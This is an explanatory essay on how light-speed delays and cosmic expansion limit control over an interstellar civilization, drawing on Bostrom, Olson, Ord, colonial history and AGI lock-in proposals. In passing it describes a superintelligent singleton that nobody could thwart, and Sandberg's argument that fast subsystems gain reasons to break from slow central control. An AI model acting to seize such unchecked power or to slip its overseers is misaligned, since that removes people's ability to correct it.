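# Light-speed limits, settlement races and the number of powers in an interstellar civilization

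## What is being asked, and what physical limits frame it?

An interstellar civilization is a society with settlements around more than one star. Humanity has not built one, so the writing about how one might govern itself is theoretical. Physicists work out what the known laws of physics allow, and philosophers and economists model how settlers would behave within those limits. The speed of light matters to nearly all of this work because no order, report or fleet can travel faster, and the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light-years away.

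Three questions recur in this literature. The first is whether a single agency could keep control of a civilization spread over many stars. The second is whether rival groups would race for unclaimed systems and use up much of the matter and energy they were racing for. The third is whether polarity, the number of independent top-level powers, becomes fixed when the settlers depart or can still change through conquest, merger or breakup. The answers depend on one another. An agency in firm control would have no rival to race, and a race that scattered settlers beyond anyone's reach might fix polarity permanently.

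### One power or several

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody could thwart its plans. It could also exist without a government, if all advanced cultures came to hold the same fundamental values, or if a moral code spread because it told its followers to favour one another, which would give everyone else a reason to join. A singleton can be as internally diverse as a liberal democracy. The opposite is a multipolar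 order, in which there are several independent powers and none can overrule the rest.

Whether a power is a singleton depends partly on distance. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within its reach, and many singletons could exist at the same time if they were too far apart to affect one another. Counting the powers in a civilization therefore requires first knowing who can reach whom.

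Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He cited the trend from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nation states and international bodies, and technologies such as better surveillance. One benefit he listed was avoiding a race that would burn up the cosmic commons, the unclaimed matter and energy in space that goes to whoever arrives first. The main danger is that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilization, with no neighbour to overtake it or take in its emigrants. The historical trend is weak evidence for the interstellar case because it all took place on one planet, where even a sailing ship could carry orders to the farthest colony within a year or two.

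### Three senses of control

"Control" can mean command by messages. The centre learns what is happening in a settlement, decides what to do and sends an order. This takes at least as long as a signal needs to make the round trip.

It can also mean local enforcement, where the centre writes the rules in advance and stations machines or officials at each settlement with the power to compel obedience. Bostrom's superintelligent machine could work like this, staying almost invisible in daily life while it guaranteed a few background conditions such as security. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of intergalactic settlement, describes "police probes" that a dominant group could send ahead to most of the reachable universe to stop breakaway groups from settling it. (A probe here is an uncrewed craft that can build industry, and more probes, from material at its destination.)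 Delay matters little to a local enforcer because it doesn't need to wait for instructions. It can still fail if it departs from its rules, or if rules written long ago no longer fit the situation.

Finally, settlements may act alike, without messages or police, because they share goals. The weakness of this arrangement is value drift, in which the goals of a group or its descendants gradually move away from the original ones. Armstrong and Sandberg expect a civilization to keep its motives uniform more easily when few generations of colonies separate the founders from the farthest settlers.

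A colony may be too far away to command and still be subject to local enforcement, or still want what its founders wanted. "Nobody on Earth could control a colony in Andromeda" is plainly true if control means command, but it is an open question if control means local enforcement or shared goals.

### How long a message takes

A light-year is the distance light covers in a year, so a distance in light-years is also the delay in years.

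| Path | One-way signal time | Shortest wait for a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to Mars | about 3 to 22 minutes, depending on the planets' positions | about 6 to 44 minutes |
| Earth to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star beyond the Sun | 4.24 years | about 8.5 years |
| Across the Milky Way | about 100,000 years | about 200,000 years |
| Earth to the Andromeda galaxy | about 2.5 million years | about 5 million years |

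An official on Mars could ask Earth for instructions and have them within an hour. An official on a planet of Proxima Centauri would wait eight and a half years, and the government on Earth might change before the question reached it. A signal crossing the Milky Way would travel for about twenty times as long as writing has existed.

Spacecraft are slower than signals, and the Lorentz factor measures what it costs them to come close. For a craft moving at speed v, with c for the speed of light, it is

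γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

A traveller's clock runs slow by the Lorentz factor, which is 2.29 at 0.9c, 7.09 at 0.99c and 22.4 at 0.999c. A trip of 100 light-years at 0.99c takes a little over 14 years for the crew, but 101 years for people at home.

The same factor determines kinetic energy, which is (γ − 1)mc² for a craft of mass m. Going from 0.9c to 0.999c multiplies the energy per kilogram by more than sixteen, but shortens the 100-light-year trip only from 111 years to just over 100. A group that must beat a rival may use that energy anyway, which is how a settlement race could become so wasteful.

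### What the expansion of space puts out of reach

The expansion of space imposes a further limit between distant galaxies. Cosmologists track the expansion with a scale factor, a(t), which equals 1 today and gives the size of large distances at time t relative to the present. Dividing an ordinary distance at time t by a(t) gives the comoving distance, which is the distance on a grid that stretches with the universe. As Davis (2025) explains in *The Expanding Universe*, galaxies that move only with the expansion stay at the same comoving distance from each other, even as the number of kilometres between them grows.

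Light passes one light-year of local space per year, but on the stretching grid it advances only 1/a(t) comoving light-years. The standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, has a constant "dark energy" that makes the expansion accelerate. Under that model, according to the philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, lengths will eventually double every 12 billion years. Light's progress across the grid then halves every 12 billion years, and like the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, the total distance stays finite however long the light travels:

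R = ∫ c dt/a(t), from now to the infinite future, ≈ 16.6 billion light-years.

The physicist S. Jay Olson gives that value in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), while Ord gets 16.5 billion light-years from slightly different inputs. Ord calls the sphere of this radius the affectable universe, meaning the region that something leaving here now at light speed could ever reach. It holds roughly 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those in the observable universe. Roughly a third of those 20 billion are more than 14.4 billion light-years away and already receding from Earth faster than light. This breaks no physical law, because the recession comes from the expansion of space. A signal can still reach these galaxies because the space expanding behind it carries it forward too.

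About three galaxies a year permanently leave the affectable universe, but Ord finds that a year's delay loses only about one part in 5 billion of its volume, and a million years' delay about 0.02%. A civilization would therefore lose little by waiting for better ships, and only competition would give it a strong reason to hurry.

Speed matters far more than an early start. A craft that holds a constant fraction of light speed can reach that fraction of the distance light can, so its share of the reachable volume is that fraction cubed. At 0.1c, it can reach a thousandth of the matter that light could reach. Holding the speed takes repeated thrust, because the expansion of the universe slows a coasting craft. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a probe that launches at 0.5c and then coasts would travel about 4 billion light-years, roughly half the distance it would cover at a steady 0.5c.

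Gravity holds planets, galaxies and clusters of galaxies together as the universe expands. Ord compares it to a spring joining two weights on a rubber sheet. A strong enough spring keeps the weights the same distance apart however far the sheet stretches. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, a bound collection of about 55 galaxies that includes Andromeda, and these will stay within reach of one another. Other groups will recede until no signal can cross the gap. Ord estimates that the Local Group will be isolated about 150 billion years from now, while *Life Versus Dark Energy* (2018), a paper on how an advanced civilization might respond to the expansion, estimates that this will happen within about 100 billion years. Simulations differ by that much, so the date is rough.

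Every path in the table of signal times therefore lies within a region where messages will always arrive eventually. Beyond the Local Group, contact eventually becomes impossible, and two-way conversation ends well before one-way messages do. Under Bostrom's definition, each isolated group could then have its own singleton.

### If dark energy is fading

That separation is permanent only if dark energy stays strong, and since 2024 cosmologists have had some reason to doubt that it will. Galaxy maps from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument in Arizona, combined with other data, fit better if dark energy changes over time. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (Lahav and Shah, 2026) puts the evidence at 3.2 to 3.4 standard deviations, down from as much as 4.2 before the supernova data were improved. Physicists require 5 to call something a discovery. One analysis the paper cites translates its own 3.2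 into odds of about five to one in favour of changing dark energy, which Lahav and Shah consider too weak to rely on heavily.

Specialists disagree about the result. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" by it, and the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou as confident that its interpretation is wrong. The evidence that the universe's expansion is accelerating now is stronger. A team confirmed the acceleration with a new analysis of stellar explosions, as Reuters reported in *Yes, the universe's expansion is still accelerating, researchers say* (2026).

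The dispute matters here because expansion in the far future determines whether some galaxies are permanently out of reach. In the changing-dark-energy model that Lahav and Shah use as an illustration, matter dominates the universe again in about 6 billion years and the expansion rate resumes its decline towards zero. *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026) works out one model in which acceleration must end. In that model, the integral for R grows without bound, and no galaxy is out of reach for ever. Signal delays would be just as long in such a universe, and rival powers would still be millions of years apart, but any argument that relies on them becoming unable to reach each other at all would fail.

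### Why settlement on this scale counts as feasible

None of this would matter much if nobody could cross the distances. Armstrong and Sandberg made the most detailed case that somebody could in 2013. Their method, which they call exploratory engineering, is to ask what known physics permits and what future engineers could plausibly build. Their case depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that people can eventually do, under their own control, anything that nature already does. This makes self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence possible, since living cells replicate and brains think. The second is that people can automate any task that anyone can perform, which makes the sheer size of a project a minor obstacle.

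The cargo is a 30-gram replicator, including its AI and manipulator arms. A one-gram acorn can grow into an oak, and the information such a machine needs would fit in a few grams at the storage density of DNA. The cautious upper bound is 500 tonnes, based on a self-replicating probe that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980.

Launchers in the home system, such as electromagnetic coilguns, supply the speed, so a probe carries fuel only for braking. That is still a heavy load. The relativistic rocket equation,

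Δv = c · tanh[(I/c) · ln(m₀/m₁)],

relates the speed a rocket can shed, Δv, to its mass before and after braking, m₀ and m₁, and to the specific impulse I, which measures how well the engine uses its fuel. The mass ratio sits inside a logarithm, so the starting mass rises exponentially as the engine gets worse. To stop 30 grams from half the speed of light, a fission rocket needs about a million times that mass.

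| Braking method | Launch mass | Speed | Galaxies in range | Probes per galaxy | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 0.5c | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 0.8c | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 0.99c | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| No main rocket; expansion slows the probe | 1 kg | 0.99c | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

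The launch times are based on the assumption that the builders can use the Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, through a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and collectors orbiting it. The collectors work at one-third efficiency and the launchers at one-half. Armstrong and Sandberg propose taking Mercury apart for material. Half of the planet's mass would cover a sphere the size of its orbit with about 3.9 kg of reflector per square metre, equivalent to an iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

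Dismantling Mercury begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. A tenth of the available power lifts material off the planet, and five years later that material is in orbit as new collectors, which beam back energy to lift more. The whole process takes a little over 31 years, and because growth is exponential, most of the mass leaves in the last four. Each probe then flies straight to its target galaxy and launches a second wave at the stars there, so two or three generations of replicators could reach nearly every star in range.

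Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as the weakest parts of the design. By their formulas, halving the fission engine's efficiency would raise the probe's starting mass from 31 tonnes to about 9,600. Powering the launches would take just under six days instead of half an hour, a trivial delay on cosmic timescales. Dust is a harder problem because the number of probes needed for one to arrive rises exponentially with the density of dangerous particles. At 0.99c, the farthest galaxies would need about 31 probes each, and ten times as much dust would raise that to around 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that travel beyond the Local Group would then become "problematic". Travel within the Local Group, where distances are about a thousand times shorter, would remain possible.

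Launching the heavier, 500-tonne replicators would take between 754 and 11,400 years of the swarm's output, depending on the engine, which is a smaller change than one might expect. Endurance is a more basic doubt, because nobody has made a machine that lasts a thousandth as long as the trip between galaxy groups would take. Ord notes that a craft must survive millions of years in transit and still be able to brake and build at the end.

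Astronomers see no trace of other civilizations, which is also some evidence against the whole scheme. If intergalactic settlement is this easy, civilizations in millions of other galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now. Perhaps such civilizations are extremely rare, or perhaps some unknown obstacle stops machines from replicating or surviving over these distances. Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that such an obstacle exists, because it would have to defeat every technology that any species ever devised.

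## How much could a home system and its colonies say to each other?

The expansion of space keeps reducing the distance a signal can still cover, so a colony's chance of talking to home depends on when settlers establish it as well as where. Olson starts with R_max, the 16.6 billion comoving light-years that light leaving now could ever cover. For anything that takes time, he subtracts the distance light could have covered meanwhile.

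### The distance budget

Suppose a ship leaves home today at a constant speed v, written as a fraction of light speed, and founds a colony at distance R. The trip uses up R/v of the budget, which is the distance light would travel in the same time. At half the speed of light, each light-year travelled uses up two light-years of the budget. The colony then signals home, home replies, the colony answers the reply, and so on. Each signal travels at light speed and uses up R.

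Olson's "degree of conversation", n, is the number of successive signals that fit into the budget. If n is 1, the colony can report its arrival but will never get an answer. If n is 2, it can also receive a reply, and if n is 3, it can respond to that reply. Let R_n be the distance at which the voyage and exactly n signals use up everything:

R_n/v + nR_n = R_max.

Multiplying by v and collecting terms gives

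R_n = vR_max/(1 + vn).

With n = 0 this becomes R₀ = vR_max, the farthest distance ships ever reach. Volume grows as the cube of the radius, so the share of the final civilization that lies within R_n is (R_n/R₀)³, or 1/(1 + vn)³.

At 0.5c, ships eventually reach 8.3 billion light-years. Colonies can signal home from as far as 5.5 billion light-years, a region with 1/1.5³, or about 30%, of the final volume. They can also get a reply within 4.15 billion light-years, which is 1/2³, or 12.5%, of the volume. The other 70% of the civilization could never tell home that it exists. The same formulas give the figures for other speeds:

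| Settlement speed | Farthest colonies (billion light-years) | Farthest colony that can signal home (billion light-years) | Share of volume that can signal home | Share that can also get a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 1.7 | 1.5 | 75% | 58% |
| 0.26c | 4.3 | 3.4 | 50% | 28% |
| 0.5c | 8.3 | 5.5 | 30% | 12.5% |
| 0.8c | 13.3 | 7.4 | 17% | 6% |
| 0.99c | 16.4 | 8.3 | 13% | 4% |

Olson's main results are that half the final volume is out of contact with home at an expansion speed of about 0.26c, and that this share approaches seven eighths as the speed approaches c. These shares can mislead, because faster expansion also increases the volume that can signal home. Going from 0.1c to 0.99c multiplies that volume by about 160, but its share falls because the total volume grows by a factor of about 970.

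As v approaches c, the greatest distance from which a colony could signal home approaches half of R_max. Ord describes the same boundary as the farthest a light-speed traveller could go and still return, and estimates that about 2 billion galaxies lie within it.

A colony beyond that limit could still receive messages from home but could never answer them. If it were 7 billion light-years away and had been reached at 0.5c, it would receive anything home sent before 9.6 billion light-years of the budget were gone. Home could send it advice or orders for a very long time without learning whether anyone had received them.

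The budget also runs down unevenly. Ord calculates that a light-speed traveller could reach half of the affectable galaxies within 30 billion years, by which time it would have covered about 79% of the distance it could ever cover. The last signals would be very hard to detect. Ord explains that a distant galaxy would seem to slow down as it approached the last moment visible from here, while its light grew dimmer and redder. After about 2 trillion years, even gamma rays from outside one's own group or cluster would have wavelengths longer than the whole region anyone could ever observe. The practical number of signals would therefore be somewhat lower than n.

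Olson asks why anyone would settle places they could never hear from. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence concerned only with its home planet would still gather resources across the cosmos, to calculate better plans and build stronger defences. Olson replies that it would gain nothing by expanding beyond R₁, because nothing learned or made there could reach home. Settlement could still continue past that point if each new colony had its own reasons to settle the next galaxy, or if the founders cared about descendants they would never hear from, as people often care about their great-great-grandchildren.

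### Neighbouring galaxies

Solving the budget equation for n gives n = R_max/R − 1/v. For nearby targets the first term is so large that the ship's speed hardly matters. Slowing from 0.5c to 0.1c reduces the total by only eight signals. Olson uses the formula to estimate that a colony in NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group at about 6 million light-years, could exchange about 2,770 signals with the Milky Way. The number falls to about 1,510 for IC 342, the nearest separate galaxy group, at 11 million light-years, and to around 70 for the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, at 230 million light-years. The figure for IC 342 equals 755 round trips, which is consistent with Ord's estimate that neighbouring groups could manage hundreds of round trips before they lose contact.

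The first message from NGC 300 would take about 6 million years to arrive. Once the expansion had doubled the distance, a message would take about 12 million years.

Gravitationally bound groups are an exception, because n has no upper limit inside them. Inhabitants of the Milky Way and Andromeda could exchange messages for as long as both survived. A reply would take 5 million years at first, but the wait would shorten as the galaxies came together. Ord expects the two to merge within 150 billion years, and the surrounding dwarf galaxies to join them within about 450 billion. If an exchange across the merged galaxy took 200,000 years, as one across the Milky Way would now, a trillion years would allow 5 million exchanges.

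### What the limit rests on

*Cosmological horizons* (2025) puts the budget at 16.59 billion light-years, with an uncertainty of 0.18 billion. If the standard cosmology, ΛCDM, is right, errors in the measured inputs would therefore change Olson's results by only about 1%.

A different kind of dark energy could change these limits far more. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 in ΛCDM. Ord notes that for any w between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and we could only ever affect a finite number of galaxies. Communication between home and its colonies would still be limited, though the limit would differ. If acceleration ends, as in *Relaxation Dark Energy*, every colony can keep talking to home without limit.

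The expansion could also reverse. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas 2026) fitted a model in which dark energy has recently begun to weaken, and found a 93.8% probability that its energy eventually settles below zero. The universe would then stop expanding and collapse, ending all communication, even within bound groups, where ΛCDM sets no limit.

The 93.8% figure holds only within one model and its starting assumptions, and that model's best fit lies in the other 6.2%, where no collapse follows. The evidence that dark energy changes at all is also fragile. In an earlier analysis of first-year data, Gialamas and his colleagues found that removing 194 nearby supernovae eliminated nearly all of the preference for changing dark energy. The three-year galaxy maps do favour a change even without supernovae, when combined with measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang.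 Schilling's description of a collapse as a "remote possibility" seems fairer than the 93.8% figure.

Olson also assumes that the frontier, the moving outer edge of settlement, advances at a constant speed. He supports this with a simulation in which every newly settled galaxy launches ships towards all galaxies within a set range. In the simulation, the frontier as a whole moves at a nearly steady pace. The v in his formulas is therefore the frontier's net speed, which would be lower if settlers made long stops to rebuild.

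He also assumes that no other civilization blocks expansion. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, found that almost any plausible sighting of another expanding civilization would imply some limit on the observer's own growth. The lost territory would be at the outer edge, where colonies are least able to signal home. A neighbour would therefore make the civilization smaller but leave a larger share of it in contact with home.

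### Delay on a faster clock

Whether eight and a half years is a long wait depends on how much happens in the meantime. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the effects of faster computing, measures delay in processor cycles. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, which is one cycle of a one-gigahertz chip, so a round trip to Proxima Centauri takes about 270 million billion cycles. Sandberg expects computers to become many orders of magnitude faster, but messages already travel at or near light speed, so more thinking would fit into each wait for a reply.

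The same applies to minds that run on fast hardware. *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on machine minds, describes a "speed superintelligence" that does what a human does but faster. To such a mind the outside world would seem very slow, as *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, summarizes. The wait it experiences is the real delay multiplied by its speed-up:

| Round trip | Real delay | At 1,000 times human speed | At 1,000,000 times human speed |
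|---|---|---|---|
| To the far side of the Earth | 0.13 seconds | 2 minutes | 37 hours |
| Earth to Mars | 6 to 44 minutes | 4 to 31 days | 11 to 84 years |
| Earth to Proxima Centauri | 8.5 years | 8,500 years | 8.5 million years |
| Across the Milky Way | 200,000 years | 200 million years | 200 billion years |

For minds running at 1,000 times human speed, Mars is about as remote as another continent was in the age of sail, and a reply from Proxima seems to take longer than all of recorded history. At a million times human speed, even messages across a single planet seem as slow as post.

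Sandberg argues that an empire cannot function if a rebellious province can dig in before troops arrive from the capital. An organization's leaders probably cannot deal with a challenge that develops faster than they can notice and answer it. If local processing gets faster while signal speed stays the same, subsystems have a reason to break away, because waiting for the centre holds them back.

Minds could also run slowly, which would make the delays seem shorter. A mind running at a millionth of human speed would experience the 200,000-year exchange across the Milky Way as about ten weeks. Ord suggests that a civilization wanting as much computation as possible would wait for the universe to cool and then compute extremely slowly, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature. He notes that other researchers have questioned how much this would gain.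 By the time the universe was that cold, the galaxy groups would have lost contact with one another, so thinking slowly would help only with communication within a group.

### Slowing every clock at once

People with biological bodies can't choose to think a million times more slowly, but they could get a similar effect from relativity. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, propose moving an entire civilization to places where time passes slowly compared with the rest of the galaxy. Slowing everyone's time together avoids the problem faced by a lone traveller, who crosses the galaxy at nearly light speed and comes home to find everyone long dead. The proposal uses only established physics and accelerations that human bodies can tolerate.

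Their cheapest scheme uses Sagittarius A*, the black hole of 4.3 million solar masses at the centre of the Milky Way. Light itself can circle a non-rotating black hole at a distance of 3M, where M stands for half the radius of its event horizon. A ship in a circular orbit at radius r, slightly farther out, has clocks that run slow by the factor

Γ = √(r/(r − 3M)),

which grows without limit as r approaches 3M. The ship is in free fall, so its passengers don't feel the enormous speed. They do feel tidal forces, because the black hole pulls unequally on different parts of the body, and this limits Γ to around 100. At that factor a message and reply between the ship and a star 100 light-years away would take 200 years outside and two years on board, and about a million stars lie within that range.

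The orbit would be about 1,900 km outside a radius of some 19 million km, and it is unstable. Small errors would grow within a minute or two, so the ship would have to correct its course constantly. It would also need between 4.5 × 10¹³ and 4.5 × 10¹⁹ watts to overcome drag from the surrounding gas. The low figure is a few times humanity's present power use, but Reiss and Feng consider the high one more realistic. They also treat the black hole as non-rotating, although measurements suggest it spins fast.

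A more ambitious scheme puts the population on ships that shuttle between meeting points. Each ship accelerates at about 1 g for half the trip, reaches a Lorentz factor of 10,000, and then slows down. A trip of 20,000 light-years takes about 20 years on board. Ships arrive at each meeting point together, so people can change ships and meet others who have aged by the same amount. A ship of 10¹³ kg, the mass of a kilometre-sized asteroid, needs about 10²² watts, and the Sun's whole output could power roughly ten thousand of them. The ships' clocks run 10,000 times slow only near the midpoint. Over the whole trip they run about 1,000 times slow on average, so a message and reply across the Milky Way would still take around 200 years of ship time.

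To keep the factor at 10,000 permanently, Reiss and Feng imagine a ring of 600,000 to 800,000 black holes with a radius of 10,000 light-years. The black holes' gravity would bend the path of a coasting ship into a closed loop, and one circuit would take a little over six years on board. They suggest that a central authority based at the ring could turn a loose confederation of ships into a "galactic empire". Moving the black holes into place would take 2 million years and about 10³² watts, or 260,000 times the Sun's output.

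None of these schemes adds a signal to Olson's count, since the clocks on board don't affect how far light can travel. They only make the wait feel shorter, and anyone who doesn't slow down has more time to act. Reiss and Feng point out that humanity went from hunting and gathering to launching interstellar probes in about 10,000 years, which is one year on a clock slowed by a Lorentz factor of 10,000. An enemy could arise and arm itself before the slowed civilization had decided how to respond.

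The enemy wouldn't need a powerful weapon, either. At that speed, hitting a 100-kilogram object drifting in the ship's path would release about as much energy as the Chicxulub asteroid impact, which killed off the dinosaurs. The ship could move less than 50,000 km sideways in a year of galactic time. Steering unpredictably would help, because the ship would arrive only a fraction of a second after its light, but an enemy could scatter many objects across its likely path.

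Reiss and Feng conclude that such civilizations would have strong reasons to hide, or to destroy potential rivals early. The same weakness exists within a civilization, because a colony that returned to ordinary time would have thousands of years to prepare for every few years that passed at the centre. The arrangement is therefore safe only if every group capable of doing harm agrees to stay slow.

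## Could one agency control colonies it cannot command in time?

Long delays prevent a central government from directing a distant colony day by day. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) concludes that beyond a certain distance a central government could not hold the colony at all. The paper, which is about how to search for aliens, treats a culture as something that exists only where people can coordinate and act together. That becomes harder as messages take longer to arrive and the threat of force from the centre becomes more remote. European colonies developed their own cultures, and in some cases the home country kept control only by sending troops across oceans at great expense.

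Wright and colleagues set the limit of a ruler's control at one "light-lifetime", the distance light travels while the ruler is alive. An "interstellar Napoleon" who lived to 80 could rule fewer than 10,000 of the Milky Way's 100 billion or more stars. Beyond that distance, they expect a "supercivilization", a set of separate civilizations that resemble one another only because they have a common origin. They compare it to the first people who left Africa, whose tribes spread too far for anyone to walk across their whole range in a lifetime.

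Wright and colleagues made the argument for a narrow purpose, to answer people who explain the absence of visible aliens by a habit of alien society, such as a dislike of travel. They reply that every colony would have to keep the habit for all time. That reply works if colonies usually grow apart. It is harder to say whether a determined founder could prevent this, and they offer historical analogies but no model for that question.

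Their limit also combines the ruler's lifespan with the speed at which cultures change. A ruler who didn't age could wait for an answer from a colony 10,000 light-years away, but the colony would have 10,000 years to change before the question arrived. Even an immortal founder who wanted lasting control would therefore have to stop cultural change or make it harmless.

### Ruling India by letter

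The English East India Company governed its Asian settlements, and later much of India, from offices in London. Mail from India took three months to reach England, according to The Postal Museum's *Postal History of India*, until Thomas Waghorn's overland route through Egypt cut the journey to 35 days.

Veevers (2015), in *The Early Modern Colonial State in Asia*, describes how London gradually lost power between about 1650 and 1750. The directors tried to restrain their employees' private dealings by creating official hierarchies at settlements such as Madras. But the employees had to build and run those institutions themselves, and they used the authority this gave them for their own ends. Later in the eighteenth century Robert Clive, who led the conquest of Bengal, used his family network to gain control over the court of directors in London.

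Delay also let officials start wars and seize territory without orders. *Inadvertent Expansion*, a study of such conquests, describes how Commodore George Lambert set off the Second Anglo-Burmese War in 1852, when getting a reply from London took about four months. Two years earlier, the explorer Gennadii Nevelskoi had annexed the Amur Basin for Russia, where getting an answer from Saint Petersburg took at least five months. By the time the news reached a capital, giving up the territory would have meant wasted money, public anger and lost prestige.

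*Inadvertent Expansion* attributes 55 of the 251 territorial gains by great powers since 1816, or 22%, to people who acted without authority from the capital. The British cases include Sind in 1843, the Punjab in 1849 and lower Burma in 1852. The count leaves out failed attempts, including those that a capital refused to accept, so it doesn't measure how often distance kept capitals from controlling their agents.

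Faster messages helped but didn't solve the problem. Shortly before his representative in southern Africa conquered Zululand in 1879, the British colonial secretary complained, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph." Even with a telegraph, ministers depended on frontier officers for information about the frontier. Officers in Russian Central Asia were hard to overrule because the only reports came from them.

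All 55 of these conquests enlarged the empire whose leaders the officials had bypassed. The officials disobeyed but did not secede, because they still wanted things that only the home country could give. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, found that the Company's contracts worked because employees could trade on their own account using Company resources and the Company could dismiss them. Salaries and the bonds that recruits posted did little. Months of delay therefore took away much of London's control over policy, but London kept the empire as long as its agents had something to lose.

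### A governor and a garrison

A reply from Proxima Centauri would take about 25 times as long as Lambert's, so the centre would have to rely on local enforcement. In a comment on *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, a reader considers putting a governor and a substantial garrison in every system, and asks why they would keep obeying a distant authority.

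If the system is 25 light-years away and the governor asks for reinforcements, the request takes 25 years to arrive. Ships travelling at half the speed of light take another 50 years, so help arrives 75 years after the call. Until then the governor has only what the garrison brought and what the colony can make, and after a generation or two most of the soldiers will have been born there. Veevers found that the Company's employees built family networks across Asia that served their own interests and gave them power independent of London. A garrison that could never go home would have even more reason to build such networks in the colony.

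The incentives that Hejeebu identified would also weaken. Dismissal is a weak threat if the replacement arrives decades later, and a colony able to build its own industry needs few goods from home. The founders could still send designs and discoveries at light speed, and could threaten to stop. That threat might keep a young colony loyal, but it would lose force once the colony could do its own research.

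### A federation

A central government that can't decide everything could leave more decisions to the colonies. Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, proposes a federal government for the Solar System. Under the principle of subsidiarity, each colony would run its own affairs, and the federation would handle only what colonies could not settle separately, above all peace between them. Colonies would belong to the federation from their foundation, under a constitution that guaranteed individual rights and that local rulers would find hard to overturn.

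Crawford argues that such a system can grow without losing its form, as the United States did when it expanded from 13 states to 50. He answers the objection that the Solar System is too big by measuring size as "effective distance", the time a message takes to arrive. By that measure the whole Solar System is smaller than the original United States, because a signal reaches Pluto in about five hours, while a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787.

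Crawford makes this argument only for the Solar System, and his measure, the time a message takes, weakens the case for extending it to other stars. Even if the letter to Georgia had taken a month, a message to Proxima Centauri would take about 50 times as long. Hanson notes that distant colonists could not take part in government as equals without slowing the whole process dramatically. Members of a parliament at stars 50 light-years apart could exchange only one question and one reply per century.

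Subsidiarity would leave fewer questions for the centre to decide, but those that remained, such as war and secession, need a quick response. Crawford acknowledges that the American federation suffered a catastrophic civil war over secession. The Union won with armies it could move in weeks. Crawford also cites the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who argued that a community has to exist before a state can govern it. If Wright and colleagues are right about culture, an interstellar federation would lose that community as it grew.

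A province made of neighbouring stars would also scatter eventually, because stars drift relative to one another. Wright and colleagues estimate that stars mix with their neighbours over about 100,000 years and that this drift would spread a settled region through the galaxy in about 100 million years. A federation on this scale would therefore need a constitution that each colony carried with it and that something in each system could enforce on its own.

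### A constitution enforced by AI

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes an enforcer that might not depend on pay, fear or relief from home. He restates an argument that Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made at length in *AGI and Lock-in*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Suppose that a dominant power wants a constitution to last indefinitely. It could take these steps:

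1. It aligns an AGI with the constitution, so that the AGI understands the text and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the power to enforce the text. The AGI might govern directly, or all police and military machines might obey the constitution, consult the AGI about unclear cases and stop anyone from building machines with other loyalties.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how it thinks, in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
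4. It reloads the original from time to time to check whether the working enforcers, which learn and change, still hold to their first goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

He presents the scheme for a power that rules one planet, but none of its steps requires a message from elsewhere. He also expects probes to carry an AGI and build radio telescopes to receive further instructions. A probe that also carried the constitution and the stored copies could set up the whole system on arrival.

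The European empires had many remote posts to fill and few good candidates, so they could not vet everyone properly. Sending copies of one mind would solve this problem, because the founders would have only one candidate to vet and could take as long as they liked.

The scheme also challenges Wright and colleagues' assumption that cultures keep changing. MacAskill argues that much of the change in past societies happened because people died, new technology appeared and parents did not pass on their values exactly. Future rulers might not die, and they might be able to choose the next generation's values, including its attachment to the regime. A civilization that had discovered nearly everything it could would have few inventions left to change it.

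### What error correction protects

The original argument adds digital error correction to keep the stored copies intact. Majority voting among copies is a simple version. Suppose that an AGI's weights fill 10 trillion bits and that each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. A single copy would pick up about 10 million errors a year. With seven copies, machines can compare every bit once a year and restore whatever value most copies hold. This fails only if at least four of the seven have flipped, which has a chance of about

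35p⁴ = 35 × (10⁻⁶)⁴ = 3.5 × 10⁻²³

per bit. For all 10 trillion bits that comes to about one uncorrected error every 3 billion years, and practical codes can do as well with much less storage.

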